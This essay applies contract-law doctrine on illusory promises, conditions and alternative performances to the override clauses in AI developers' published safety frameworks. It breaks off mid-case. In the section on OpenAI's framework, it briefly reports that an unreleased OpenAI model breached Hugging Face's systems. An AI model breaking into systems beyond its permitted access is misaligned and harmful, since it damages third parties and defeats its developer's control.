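# Conditions beyond the promisor's control as a cure for illusory promises, and override clauses in AI safety frameworks

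## Illusory promises and the override clauses in AI safety frameworks

In contract law, an illusory promise is a statement that sounds like a promise but by its terms leaves the speaker free to perform or not. "I will sell you my car if I feel like it" is an example, and a court will not find a contract in those words. "I will sell you my car if it rains tomorrow" is a real promise, even though the owner may never have to sell, because she does not control the weather and must sell if it rains.

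The same distinction applies to the safety policies published by companies building the most advanced AI models. In these policies, a company commits to certain safeguards but keeps a power to change or lower them. Some policies let the company use that power whenever it likes, while others require that a competitor act first, for instance by releasing a dangerous model without protections. Like the rain, the competitor's conduct seems to be a condition outside the promisor's control. Whether it also keeps the commitment from being illusory is less clear, partly because a company that publishes a policy is not selling something to a buyer, as in the car example.

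### Promise, consideration and condition

A promise is a statement, or other conduct, by which one person (the promisor) gives another (the promisee) good reason to believe that the promisor has made a commitment. US courts normally enforce a promise only if there is consideration for it. Under section 71 of the Second Restatement of Contracts, an act or a return promise counts as consideration if the promisor seeks it in exchange for his promise and the promisee gives it in exchange for that promise. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* begins the topic with this section. The Restatement, the usual starting point, is the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, first issued in 1932 and issued in a second version in 1981. Courts find it persuasive, although it is not itself law.

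What someone gives in exchange for a promise need not have monetary value. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (New York Court of Appeals, 1891), an uncle had promised his nephew $5,000 to give up drinking, using tobacco, swearing, and playing cards or billiards for money until he turned 21. The nephew did so, but the uncle died without paying. His executor argued that the nephew had lost nothing because abstaining was good for him. Judge Parker considered this irrelevant. The nephew had a legal right to smoke and drink, and it was enough that he "restricted his lawful freedom of action" in reliance on his uncle's promise.

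That reasoning also explains why an illusory promise fails. Suppose a buyer promises $500 for the car and the owner replies that she will sell if she feels like it. Her reply doesn't limit what she can do, so it is not consideration for the buyer's promise, and the buyer can walk away too. *Promissory Estoppel and Reliance on Illusory Promises* (Metzger and Phillips, 1990) defines an illusory promise as an expression in promissory form that imposes no obligation on the promisor.

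When an owner agrees to sell her car if it rains tomorrow, lawyers call the rain a condition, meaning an event that is not certain to occur and on which a duty to perform depends. As soon as she makes the deal, she gives up her freedom to keep the car if it rains. If it stays dry, she keeps the car without breaking her promise, but that outcome depends on the weather, not on her choice.

Both car examples come from H2O's *Illusory Promises*, a chapter in a free online casebook. A third example from the chapter is more instructive: "I'll sell you my car if I mow the lawn tomorrow." Anyone walking past can check whether the lawn has been mowed, but the promise is probably still illusory because the owner can choose whether to mow it. Naming an event is therefore not enough, and it matters a good deal who controls the event. Sections 76 and 77 of the Second Restatement contain the general rules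 for promises with conditions and promises with alternatives.

Commercial contracts can have the same defect without an "if." When a seller agrees to supply as much of a good as the buyer chooses to order, with no minimum, the buyer has promised nothing, because it may order zero. H2O cites *Indiana-American Water Co. v. Town of Seelyville* (1998), in which the Indiana Court of Appeals called this type of contract illusory and unenforceable unless the buyer must purchase at least a guaranteed minimum.

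### What safety frameworks are

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

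Most of these documents set thresholds. The developer describes a level of ability that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help a novice produce a known biological weapon, and commits to having particular protections in place once a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is typical in its wording, states that OpenAI does not deploy models that reach a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

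METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. Developers use the update provisions. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and calls the policy a living document. A ninth, version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

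OpenAI's framework is also changing. In August 2026, after one of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. Two weeks later, the company was still applying the existing thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, designated its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI (2026) has also written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The April 2025 text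 is therefore the one to analyze, though it may soon be replaced.

### Two kinds of override clause

An override clause lets the developer lower, suspend or replace a commitment in its safety framework. Freedom to do more than the framework requires is not an override. For example, Anthropic made clear in April 2026 that it may pause development even where its policy does not require a pause, and this did not weaken any commitment.

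Some override clauses are unconditioned, meaning the developer may use them without any stated event having occurred. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and under the Preparedness Framework the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations." A board committee oversees the decisions. But nothing has to happen before leadership may reject a recommendation, and the quoted sentence sets no standard for doing so. Leadership could reject a recommendation because it is too weak or because it is too expensive.

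Other override clauses have an outside trigger, an event beyond the developer's control that must occur before the clause takes effect. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the April 2025 version, OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An outside trigger can also govern a commitment itself, so that the developer takes on or keeps a duty only while its rivals behave in a certain way. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

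These closely resemble the two car sentences, with leadership's power to reject in the place of "if I feel like it" and the rival's release in the place of the rain. But rain creates the owner's duty to sell, whereas a rival's release loosens a duty that OpenAI has already stated. So if the trigger adds any legal content, it would do so before the rival acts, when the trigger clause gives OpenAI no permission to lower its requirements. After the release, OpenAI "may" adjust them, and how much discretion that word leaves is a separate question.

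### Why a published policy is not by itself a bargain

Developers publish their frameworks on their websites, and readers pay nothing and promise nothing in return. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, called it a "voluntary framework." Under the definition in section 71, there is no exchange and therefore no contract, however firm the language is.

A credible safety policy probably does attract customers, recruits and friendly regulators, and that may well be why some frameworks exist. But the goodwill a developer hopes for is a motive for its promise rather than consideration, because no reader has agreed to give it in return. Verkerke reprints a passage from Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Common Law* that draws this distinction. A painter who agrees to paint a picture for $500 may chiefly want fame, but the consideration is the $500, because the agreement itself treats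 the money as the inducement for the promise.

A promise made to the public can be enforceable. In *St. Peter v. Pioneer Theatre Corp.* (Iowa 1940), a cinema advertised a $275 prize for the person whose name it drew at its weekly "bank night." People entered by signing a register, and the winner had three minutes to come forward. The manager told one man who came to claim the prize that he was one second late, and the theatre later argued in court that it had received no consideration for its promise. The Supreme Court of Iowa enforced the promise. But the theatre had asked members of the public to sign up and attend, and they had done so, whereas a developer that posts a safety framework typically doesn't ask its readers to do anything.

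Consideration doctrine therefore applies directly only where someone has made the framework part of a bargain. For example, a hospital buying access to a model might insist that the developer promise to follow its own framework for the length of the contract. The developer will usually have promised other things too, above all the access itself, and those promises can support the hospital's promise to pay. The contract's enforceability would depend on the framework clause only if that clause were all the developer gave. More often, the dispute would be over the narrower question of whether the clause gave the hospital anything, given that the developer can override the framework.

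The test for illusory promises remains useful for reading a safety framework even when the framework is not part of a bargain. The test is whether the text rules out any conduct. If the developer could do anything and still comply, no court could find a breach under any legal theory. If the text does rule something out, bodies of law other than contract may attach consequences to doing it. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

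### Promise, consideration and definiteness

Contract lawyers distinguish three questions that discussions of whether a safety commitment is "binding" tend to conflate: whether the parties have made a promise, whether it is definite enough to enforce, and whether it is supported by consideration. A statement can pass any two of these tests and fail the third, and Verkerke discusses each separately.

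In "I will sell you my car for $500 if I feel like it," the owner specifies the car and the price and asks for something in return, but doesn't commit to selling. Many sentences in AI safety documents are also non-committal, some openly so. When Anthropic set out its plans for a stricter tier of safeguards in October 2024, it labeled them "non-binding descriptions." OpenAI's sentence about not deploying models above the High threshold is worded as a promise, so the question is whether another clause withdraws it.

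Suppose the owner offers the car as a gift instead of selling it, saying, "I will give you my car if it rains tomorrow." This is a real promise with a condition outside her control, and it is clear which car she means, but it lacks consideration because she asks for nothing in return. The legal scholar Stanley Henderson, whom Verkerke quotes, defended the consideration requirement because people may make such promises without the care that an exchange encourages, and because these promises are the least likely to serve a useful economic function. A published safety framework resembles the gift more than the sale, although developers draft their frameworks much more carefully than people make the promises Henderson had in mind. The promisee's reliance can sometimes take the place of consideration under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, which Metzger and Phillips trace.

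Definiteness is the remaining test. "I will sell you one of my cars, at some price, if it rains tomorrow" has an outside condition and asks for payment, but a court could not tell which car the owner must hand over or for how much. Metzger and Phillips treat indefinite and illusory promises as distinct but overlapping. They overlap because a duty vague enough to fit any conduct leaves the promisor as free as having no duty at all. OpenAI's undertaking to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is close to being this vague. A court might interpret the phrase using the more detailed safeguards that OpenAI describes elsewhere in the framework, or it might conclude that "sufficiently" means whatever OpenAI decides it means.

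Vague commitments are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders have difficulty determining whether a company has kept them. The study's scores suggest that some of this vagueness is avoidable: a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. An outside trigger does not fix the vagueness, because nobody can tell how far a developer has lowered its commitments after a rival acts if nobody could tell what they required before.

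## The Restatement's rule on alternative and conditional promises

A definite promise can still leave its maker a way out, as when an owner promises to sell her car if it rains or a buyer reserves the right to cancel an order. Both Restatements distinguish ways out that make a promise illusory from those that only limit it. They apply different rules to conditional promises, which depend on an event, and promises of alternative performances, which the promisor may keep in any of several ways. A lawyer could plausibly put an override clause in either category.

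### Conditional promises in the First Restatement

Under section 77 of the First Restatement, "any promise whether absolute or conditional is a sufficient consideration," apart from the exceptions in the next three sections. Williams (1931), in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute*, reprinted the text with the drafters' comments and added notes on Missouri cases.

One objection to this rule is that if the condition never happens, the promisor can keep the promise by doing nothing, so the other side seems to have received nothing in exchange. The Restatement answers in a comment that this "alone does not prevent the promise from being sufficient consideration," but doesn't explain why. Samuel Williston, its chief drafter, had already given a reason in *The Law of Contracts*: the condition may happen, and that possibility involves a "chance of detriment" to the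 promisor, which is enough.

A fire insurer earns its premium even if the house never burns, because the homeowner bargained for a promise to pay if there was a fire. According to a passage that Williston quotes, a person who acts in return for a conditional promise and receives that promise "gets all that he is entitled to by his act."

In *Chappell v. McMillan* (1910), decided by the Supreme Court of New Mexico, the condition was a third party's business decision, as it would be in a clause about a rival's release. The Carthage Coal Company had given Daniel McMillan until mid-August 1904 to exercise an option to buy its mine for $75,000. In July the company, apparently doubting that he would buy, made a backup deal with Delos Chappell. If McMillan did not buy, Chappell had to take over the mine on August 16, work it and pay a royalty on the coal, and he could buy it for $65,000. If McMillan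 bought, the company would pay Chappell $10,000. McMillan bought on July 23. Chappell had not yet dug any coal or paid anything, and the trial court canceled his contract for "an entire failure of consideration."

The Supreme Court disagreed. Chappell's side of the bargain was his promise to run the mine if McMillan didn't buy it, and he had given that promise in full on the day he made the deal. Until McMillan decided, Chappell had to stay ready to run the mine, which Justice Abbott thought would keep anyone without a lot of money out of other ventures. Abbott compared him to an accident insurer, whose customer must pay for the policy even if he gets through the year without an accident. One justice dissented, and Chappell did not win his $10,000 in that ruling, because the court sent the case back to let the company raise any other defense it had. But the ruling on consideration directly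 concerns a duty that a third party's decision ended before it began.

### Promises with a free alternative

The exceptions to section 77 cover promises that burden the promisor too little. Section 78 excludes a promise that the promisor knows he can perform by doing something that would not itself be consideration. The usual example is a promise to do what the law already requires, such as paying an undisputed debt or carrying out an official duty.

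Section 79 extends this idea to promises that leave the promisor a choice. Such a promise fails "if any of these courses of conduct would be insufficient consideration" on its own. Applying this rule means listing everything the promisor may do without breaking the promise and asking whether each option would support a contract if the other side had bargained for it alone. If even one option fails this test, it is a free alternative and defeats the whole promise, however valuable the other options are, because the promisor can always choose it.

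The Restatement's illustrations show that a notice requirement can decide whether a promise is consideration. Suppose A agrees to serve as B's agent for three years, and B agrees but reserves a power to cancel at any time. B has given no consideration, since he can cancel without giving anything up, even an hour after signing. If B has to give thirty days' notice, he has given consideration, because he is bound to keep A as his agent for at least thirty days, and a promise of thirty days' agency would be consideration by itself. The three-year term doesn't affect the analysis, since it is only how long the agency lasts if B never cancels.

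In another illustration, A offers to sell B up to 5,000 bushels of wheat at $2 each, as many as B chooses to order within thirty days, and B agrees to buy whatever he orders. B has promised nothing, because he does not have to order any. If he promises to order at least 1,000 bushels, there is a contract, even though he is still free to choose how many of the other 4,000 to order.

The Restatement finds consideration when A promises to sell B some goods "unless A should decide not to sell the goods to anyone." This result is less obvious because A can get out by changing his mind, much as he could if he had said "I will sell you my car if I feel like it." But to refuse B, A has to turn away every other buyer as well, and B might have paid for that restraint alone, for instance to keep the goods away from a competitor.

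By contrast, A promises either to give B a book or to pay B a debt that is undisputed and already due. Paying the debt may cost A far more than the book, but he already owes the money, so paying it isn't consideration and his promise fails.

Both cases have counterparts in AI. A developer might promise a customer certain safeguards unless it takes the model off the market. It could stop providing the safeguards only by giving up all its sales, much like the seller who may sell to no one. A developer might instead reserve the right to fall back from the promised safeguards to whatever the law requires. That fallback resembles paying the old debt. The developer already owes the public compliance with the law, so promising it to the customer adds nothing to the bargain, even if compliance is expensive.

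Murray (1933), in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts Annotated with Kentucky Decisions*, found that Kentucky courts had made much the same distinction. They enforced a promise to employ someone for as long as the employer used patent rights the employee had assigned to it, and another for as long as the employer stayed in business on the Ohio River. Each employer could end its obligation, but only by giving up the patents or its business on the river. The courts would not enforce a mineral lease that the lessee could abandon at its discretion. They also released a seller whose buyer could refuse any goods it found it could not use for any unforeseen reason. That contract did mention a reason, but apparently the buyer judged whether one existed, and the same difficulty arises with an outside trigger when the promisor judges whether it has occurred.

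Kentucky judges sometimes interpreted a promise so that it was not illusory. When a promisor had promised to deliver what it "could or would," the court read the phrase as "could," so the amount depended on the promisor's ability rather than its wishes.

### Sections 76 and 77 of the Second Restatement

The 1981 Restatement keeps most of this law but renumbers it. The old section 79 on alternative promises became section 77, and the rule on conditional promises moved to section 76.

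Section 77, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Formation*, begins with the general rule that a promise is not consideration if its maker "reserves a choice of alternative performances." There are two exceptions. Under 77(a), the promise counts if "each of the alternative performances would have been consideration" by itself. This states the old section 79 in reverse and gives the same results for the agent, the wheat buyer and the seller who may sell to no one.

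Under 77(b), one alternative that would be consideration on its own is enough if there is, or appears to the parties to be, a "substantial possibility" that events will eliminate the alternatives that would not be consideration before the promisor chooses. Section 79 of the First Restatement had no such exception. On its wording, an alternative that would not be consideration defeated the promise even if it was likely to disappear soon.

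Clause (b) removes the mismatch between that wording and what courts and writers had already accepted. Williston had written in his treatise that a contract may end the promisor's right to choose "by a certain time or on a certain contingency," after which he has a single duty. If a promise can become a firm duty without any further act by the promisor, it is strange to say that he committed himself to nothing when he made it.

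Section 76(1) is more favorable to the promisee. A conditional promise fails as consideration only if the promisor knows, when making it, that the condition cannot occur. Even an unlikely condition is enough, since section 76 doesn't require a "substantial possibility." Conditions based on an event that has already happened or failed to happen raise separate problems, as Williston recognized.

Promisors would therefore prefer to describe every way out of a promise as a condition, but section 76(2) prevents this. If the condition is something the promisor does, the promise counts as a promise of alternatives and must satisfy section 77, unless the promisor also promises to make the condition happen.

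Suppose an owner promises to sell her car if she mows the lawn tomorrow. The promise is worded as a conditional, but in substance it lets her choose between mowing the lawn and selling the car, or leaving the lawn alone and keeping the car. Under section 76(2), a court would ask whether leaving the lawn alone would be consideration by itself. Normally nobody would bargain for that, so her promise is probably illusory. If she also promises to mow the lawn, the problem disappears, because she can no longer keep the car without breaking a promise.

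The "probably" is needed because a neighbor who works nights might well offer her money not to run the mower, just as the uncle in *Hamer v. Sidway* promised his nephew money not to smoke. Section 77 concerns what would have been consideration if the parties had bargained for it, and on a very literal reading almost any restraint would qualify. That reading would save promises that most lawyers would call illusory. The seller who may sell to no one is a better guide, because by choosing that alternative he gives up something that the buyer has an evident reason to care about.

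Rain needs none of this analysis, since the owner doesn't choose the weather. Her promise to sell if it rains stays under section 76(1).

The same division applies to triggers in AI contracts. A clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases an unprotected model depends on what someone else does, but a clause that lets it do so when it releases its own next model depends on its own act and has to satisfy section 77. This is true even though the public can verify both release dates equally well. The developer will often want to release its next model anyway, and the release gives the customer nothing in return for the lost protection.

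### The buyer who could cancel before shipment

*Gurfein v. Werbelovsky* (1922), decided by the Supreme Court of Connecticut, shows how an event can end a promisor's option to cancel without obligation. Gurfein offered to buy five cases of glass, and Werbelovsky, who was to ship them within three months, accepted by letter. The letter ended, "You have the option to cancel the above order before shipment."

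Gurfein never tried to cancel. He repeatedly demanded the glass and eventually sued. Werbelovsky, the seller, then argued that a buyer with an option to cancel has promised nothing, so his own promise to sell lacked consideration and he was free to keep the glass.

Justice Beach agreed that there is no contract when one side has an unconditional power to cancel. He therefore asked whether the seller ever had a right to make the buyer take the glass and pay for it that the buyer "could not prevent or nullify." He found that the seller had this right at the start. The buyer could cancel only before shipment, but the seller could ship at any time within the three months. By shipping at the same time as he accepted the order, the seller could have ended the option before the buyer could use it. Such a right was enough to make a contract, even if it existed only "for the shortest space of time."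 The court set aside the judgment for the seller.

Under section 77, the buyer had two alternatives. He could take the glass and pay, or he could cancel, and only the first would be consideration. Shipment would eliminate the option to cancel, and the buyer couldn't stop the seller from shipping.

The contract depended on the option ending at shipment. If the letter had allowed Gurfein to cancel at any time until he paid, Werbelovsky would have gained nothing by shipping immediately. Gurfein could have waited for the glass to arrive, checked the market price and sent it back. Nothing the seller or anyone else did would have committed him to the purchase, and the contract would have failed.

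Beach seems to have required less than 77(b) later did. He was satisfied with a single instant in which the seller could act, whereas 77(b) requires a substantial possibility that the free alternative will disappear before the promisor chooses. The difference is slight on these facts because the seller could ship whenever he liked, but it could be decisive in a contract where the event that would remove the free alternative is unlikely.

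Beach also distinguished whether a contract existed from whether it was wise. If the seller had left himself only a moment in which to hold the buyer to the deal, the contract "may have been improvident, but it was not void." Under a similar rule in section 79 of the Second Restatement, which Verkerke reprints, once there is consideration, the values exchanged need not be equivalent and "mutuality of obligation" is not required. Werbelovsky had complained of a lack of mutuality. Murray observed that Kentucky judges who used this phrase about such agreements meant only that consideration was missing. So a customer who pays for a promise with many ways out may have an enforceable contract that is still a bad bargain.

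### When the event opens the way out

A clause triggered by a rival's release works in the opposite direction from the one in *Gurfein*. Gurfein was free to withdraw at first, and shipment would have ended that freedom. A developer with an outside trigger is bound from the start and becomes free to withdraw only when the rival's release occurs.

Another difference is that Werbelovsky could end the buyer's option himself by shipping, whereas an AI developer's customer can't stop a rival from releasing a model. This lack of control may make the promise less valuable to the customer, but it shouldn't affect whether there is consideration, because what matters is that the promisor doesn't control the event. In *Chappell*, neither the mining company nor Chappell could decide for McMillan whether to buy the mine.

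A rival-release clause is most naturally read as a conditional promise under section 76. The developer promises to maintain certain safeguards until a rival releases a comparable model without them, an event the developer does not control. *Chappell* is close authority because McMillan's purchase ended Chappell's duty, as a rival's release would end the developer's. The promise would fail under 76(1) only if the developer knew from the outset that its duty could never arise.

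A court might instead apply 77(b) and treat the developer as having two alternatives, which are to keep the safeguards in place for the whole term or to drop them if a rival acts. Only keeping them would be consideration. But if no rival acts before the term ends, the developer never gets the chance to drop them. On this reading, the promise is consideration as long as that outcome was a substantial possibility when the parties made the contract.

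Section 77(b) fits this case somewhat awkwardly because it refers to events that "eliminate" an alternative, which suggests that the promisor already has a choice, as Gurfein did. Here the choice never arose, and the passage of time rules it out. Even so, it would be odd to enforce a promise when the promisor starts out free and may later become bound, but not when the promisor starts out bound and may later become free.

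The two readings could produce different results when a rival's release is almost certain. Suppose a contract lasts a year and everyone in the industry expects a rival to release an unprotected model within two months. The promise might fail as consideration under section 77(b), because a court could find no substantial possibility that the developer will go the whole year without gaining a way out. It could still be consideration under section 76, because expecting a release is not the same as knowing that the duty can never arise.

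The conditional reading seems better here because safeguards are a continuing service. The developer has to provide them on each day without a release, and a release in March doesn't cancel what the developer owed in February. The drafters' example of an agency that can be cancelled on thirty days' notice is similar. The principal may be almost certain to cancel but still has to accept a month of the agent's service, which is enough to keep the principal's promise from being illusory.

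### A promise of level 3 safeguards

Suppose a hospital agrees to pay a developer $100,000 in exchange for the developer's promise to maintain "level 3" safeguards for the coming year on the model the hospital uses. The contract precisely lists what level 3 includes and has a shorter list for level 2. The law doesn't already require any of these safeguards. The hospital gets access to the model under a separate contract, so only the developer's promise about safeguards can support the hospital's promise to pay.

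In one version of the contract, the developer adds an unconditioned override, "We may lower or suspend these safeguards at any time." The developer could suspend everything an hour after signing and still comply. It gives up nothing by suspending the safeguards, so the promise fails under 77(a), and no event can take that option away, so it also fails under 77(b). The hospital doesn't have to pay, and the developer doesn't have to provide anything. If the developer did provide level 3 for a few months, it might recover something for that period, since Murray found that Kentucky courts allowed recovery for the part of an illusory agreement that one side had already carried out.

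In the other version, the developer uses an outside trigger and writes, "We may lower or suspend these safeguards if another developer releases a model of similar ability without comparable safeguards." Assume for now that both sides can tell whether such a release has happened, although in practice the developer might claim the right to judge that for itself.

The table compares these two versions with a contract that has no override and with some other ways of limiting the developer's freedom.

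| Override clause | What the developer owes before a rival's release | What it owes afterwards | Is its promise consideration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Level 3 | Level 3 | Yes |
| Unconditioned | Nothing that it can't drop at once | The same | No |
| Unconditioned, on thirty days' notice | Level 3 for at least thirty days | The same | Yes |
| Unconditioned, but never below level 2 | At least level 2 | The same | Yes |
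| Outside trigger | Level 3 | Level 3 until the developer lowers it, with no minimum after that | Yes |
| Outside trigger, but never below level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 until the developer lowers it, then at least level 2 | Yes |

With the bare outside trigger, the developer's promise is consideration because of what the developer owes before the rival's release. After the release, the hospital is not much better off than it would have been under an unconditioned override. The table shows that a notice period or a minimum level also makes the promise consideration and, unlike the bare trigger, protects the hospital after the release.

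Williston's distinction between limited and unlimited choices explains why a minimum helps. Someone who promises to give any one of a thousand listed things has made a real promise, because even the least valuable of them is something. Someone who promises to give anything he chooses has not made a real promise, because he could satisfy it with something "so infinitely near nothing" that it would have no value. A power to "adjust" safeguards with no stated minimum may be an unlimited choice of this kind, even though "adjust" sounds milder than "suspend."

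If the clause says the developer "may" lower its safeguards after a rival's release, the developer must probably keep them at level 3 until it decides to lower them. Williston described contracts in which the promisor has one primary duty and a right to substitute another. A fire insurer, for example, often has the right to rebuild a house instead of paying for it, but it owes money until it chooses to rebuild. On that analysis, a developer that let its level 3 safeguards lapse after a rival's release, without deciding to lower them, would be in breach.

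### What the hospital could recover

If a promisor breaks a promise that he could have kept in several ways, a court has to decide which performance to value. Courts generally choose the one that would have been least onerous for the promisor or, in other formulations, least valuable to the promisee. In *Walker v. Hayes*, a 1956 New Hampshire case, the defendant could satisfy her obligation in either cash or stock, and she failed to choose by the deadline. The plaintiff argued that the choice had passed to him. The court disagreed and, following the First Restatement, measured his damages by the alternative producing "the smallest recovery." A few courts had decided otherwise, and Williston traced their mistake to a passage by the English jurist Edward Coke about grants rather than contracts.

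This rule makes it easy to express the difference between the override clauses in money. Suppose that level 3 is worth $10,000 a month to the hospital and level 2 is worth $6,000. After four months, the developer abandons all its safeguards without notice. After eight months, a rival releases an unprotected model, and the hospital sues at the end of the year. The calculation excludes any unpaid part of the hospital's fee.

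With no override, the hospital recovers $80,000 for the eight lost months of level 3. With an unconditioned override, it recovers nothing. If the override had a floor at level 2, the hospital would recover $48,000, the value of eight months of level 2, because that is the least the developer could have provided. If the override instead required thirty days' notice, the hospital would recover about $10,000, because the developer could have given notice on the day it stopped and owed only one more month.

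With an outside trigger, the developer had no choice of level during the four months before the rival's release. It owed level 3, so the hospital recovers $40,000 for that period. Recovery for the last four months depends on the contract. If the release left the developer free to choose any level, the minimum is zero and the total stays at $40,000. A floor at level 2 would add $24,000. But if level 3 remained the developer's primary duty until it chose a lower level, and it never did, the hospital could claim level 3 for those months too and recover the full $80,000.

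Real damages would be much harder to prove. A safeguard that prevents a rare disaster has no obvious monthly value, and a hospital that suffered no harm might struggle to prove any loss. The arithmetic shows only how the contract's wording limits the claim, before any evidence of loss is considered.

McLauchlan's *An Unsound Rule for the Assessment of Contract Damages* argues that the rule conflicts with the compensatory principle, under which damages should put the promisee where performance would have put it. It also argues that exceptions have already cut the rule back so far that courts should abandon it. A court that accepted this argument would presumably ask what the developer would actually have done. If its other customers would have insisted on level 3 even after a rival's release, an award based on the bare minimum would undercompensate the hospital. The usual answer is that the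 hospital never bargained for more than the minimum. That seems persuasive when the developer had a real choice, but less so when the evidence shows that the developer never intended to use that choice.

The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by, for example, requiring the developer to either maintain level 3 after a rival's release or pay the hospital $5,000 a month. Each alternative would then be consideration by itself, so the promise would satisfy 77(a) without relying on the trigger. If the developer did neither, the hospital could normally claim the $5,000. According to Williston, when one alternative is a fixed payment, courts award that sum even if the other performance would have been cheaper for the promisor, unless the sum is a penalty.

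## Events a party does not control: a buyer unable to pay and a competitor's lower price

Few events are as independent of a promisor as the weather. A buyer's ability to pay depends partly on how he manages his money, and an AI developer's decision to release a model may depend partly on what its rivals, including the promisor, are doing. Courts have enforced promises that depended on events the promisor could partly influence, and their reasons help in judging a clause triggered by a rival's release.

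### A buyer who "cannot" pay

In March 1949, the owners of a property on Haverford Avenue in Philadelphia agreed to sell it to a buyer named DiBenedetto for $8,500. He paid $100 at signing and had until July 1, 1951, to pay the rest. The agreement let him cancel, owe nothing more and get his deposit back if he "cannot make the settlement," meaning complete the purchase. In June 1951 he went to the trust company at the appointed time, ready to pay. The owners didn't come and refused to transfer the property.

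The trial court dismissed the buyer's suit for lack of mutuality of obligation, reasoning that if he could cancel as he pleased, the owners were not bound either. In *DiBenedetto v. DiRocco* (1953), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reversed, holding that "cannot" in the agreement meant inability, not unwillingness. If the owners had sued him for refusing to buy, he could have defended himself only by proving that he was unable to complete the purchase.

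Suppose that by 1951 similar properties were selling for $7,000. A buyer who could cancel if he "will not" make the settlement would cancel and buy one of those. DiBenedetto, with $8,400 in the bank, would have had to complete a purchase he regretted. He accepted that risk when he signed, and his acceptance is what the owners got in exchange for their promise. In the Restatement's terms, his inability to pay was a condition, not an alternative performance he could choose.

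The agreement required the buyer to give six months' notice of his intention to buy, which he did in December 1950. The court treated this notice as an admission that he was able to pay. This step in its reasoning is weaker, because a buyer who has the money in December may have lost it by June. That mattered little here, since he did turn up with the money. The court also gave a second reason, which does not rely on the word "cannot." Even if the agreement had only given him an option to buy, the $100 and the seal on the document supported that option, and he became bound when he exercised it.

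The opinion doesn't address a buyer who makes himself unable to pay, for instance by spending the money on a boat. Read literally, "cannot" would let him cancel. A separate legal rule covers parties who cause the event that excuses them.

An AI developer could use the same two wordings. If it promised a hospital level 3 safeguards "unless we cannot maintain them," it would have to show that something prevented it from maintaining them, such as the failure of a supplier whose monitoring software it could not replace. If it wrote "unless we choose not to maintain them," it would not have to show this. Under the first wording, the parties could still dispute whether great expense counts as inability, a question that did not arise in *DiBenedetto*.

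### A printer's price and its rivals' prices

In *James Maccalum Printing Co. v. Graphite Compendius Co.* (1910), decided by the Missouri Court of Appeals, the condition depended partly on competitors' prices. The defendant published a catalogue of American manufacturers' advertisements. In 1905 it hired Maccalum to print the first issue at $9.60 per page of new matter and agreed to give Maccalum the work on "succeeding issues" if Maccalum's price was no higher than that of other responsible firms.

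Maccalum printed the second issue in 1906 at the same price. For the third, in 1908, it bid $9.95 a page. According to Maccalum's petition, this was no higher than other responsible firms were asking, but the publisher gave the job to a New York press at a much higher price. Maccalum claimed $2,000, half for lost profit and half for the type, materials and labor it had paid for to print in so many languages.

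The publisher argued that its promise to hire Maccalum lacked consideration because Maccalum had never promised to bid on later issues. The court agreed that Maccalum was free not to bid. But Maccalum had promised to print the first issue, allegedly for less than it would have charged without the prospect of later work, and that promise was consideration for all of the publisher's promises. The court compared the arrangement to an option to buy property, where the buyer pays now for the right to decide later whether to buy.

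The court had more trouble deciding how long the promise lasted. Maccalum claimed a preference on every future issue of the catalogue. The court was reluctant to read a perpetual duty into ambiguous words, but "issues" was plural, so the preference had to cover at least two. The 1908 catalogue was the second after the original, and the court sent the case back for trial. It did not explain which firms would count as "responsible," although the publisher had attacked the contract as too vague.

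Williams's Missouri notes cite the case under the First Restatement's rule that a conditional promise is generally sufficient consideration. The publisher's duty to give Maccalum the later work depended on what other printers charged, and the court counted that promise as part of what Maccalum received. But the case supports the rule only up to a point, because the publisher had also promised $9.60 a page, which would have been consideration by itself. The contract therefore resembles one in which a hospital buys access to a model and a set of safeguards together for one price. The case doesn't settle whether a promise triggered by a competitor is sufficient consideration when it is all that one side has given.

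### A supplier's right to match a better offer

A dispute over carbon black, a material used in rubber products, came much closer to that question. In 2010 Continental Carbon agreed to sell BRC, a maker of rubber parts for the automotive industry, about 1.8 million pounds a year for five years. Under a "Meet or Release" clause, if BRC received an offer from another supplier that it believed was better, Continental could either match it or release BRC from any further obligation.

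When demand exceeded Continental's production in 2011, Continental failed to fill some of BRC's orders. BRC bought elsewhere at a higher price and sued. The trial court awarded BRC nearly $1 million on the theory that Continental had to supply all the carbon black BRC needed and BRC had to buy all of it from Continental.

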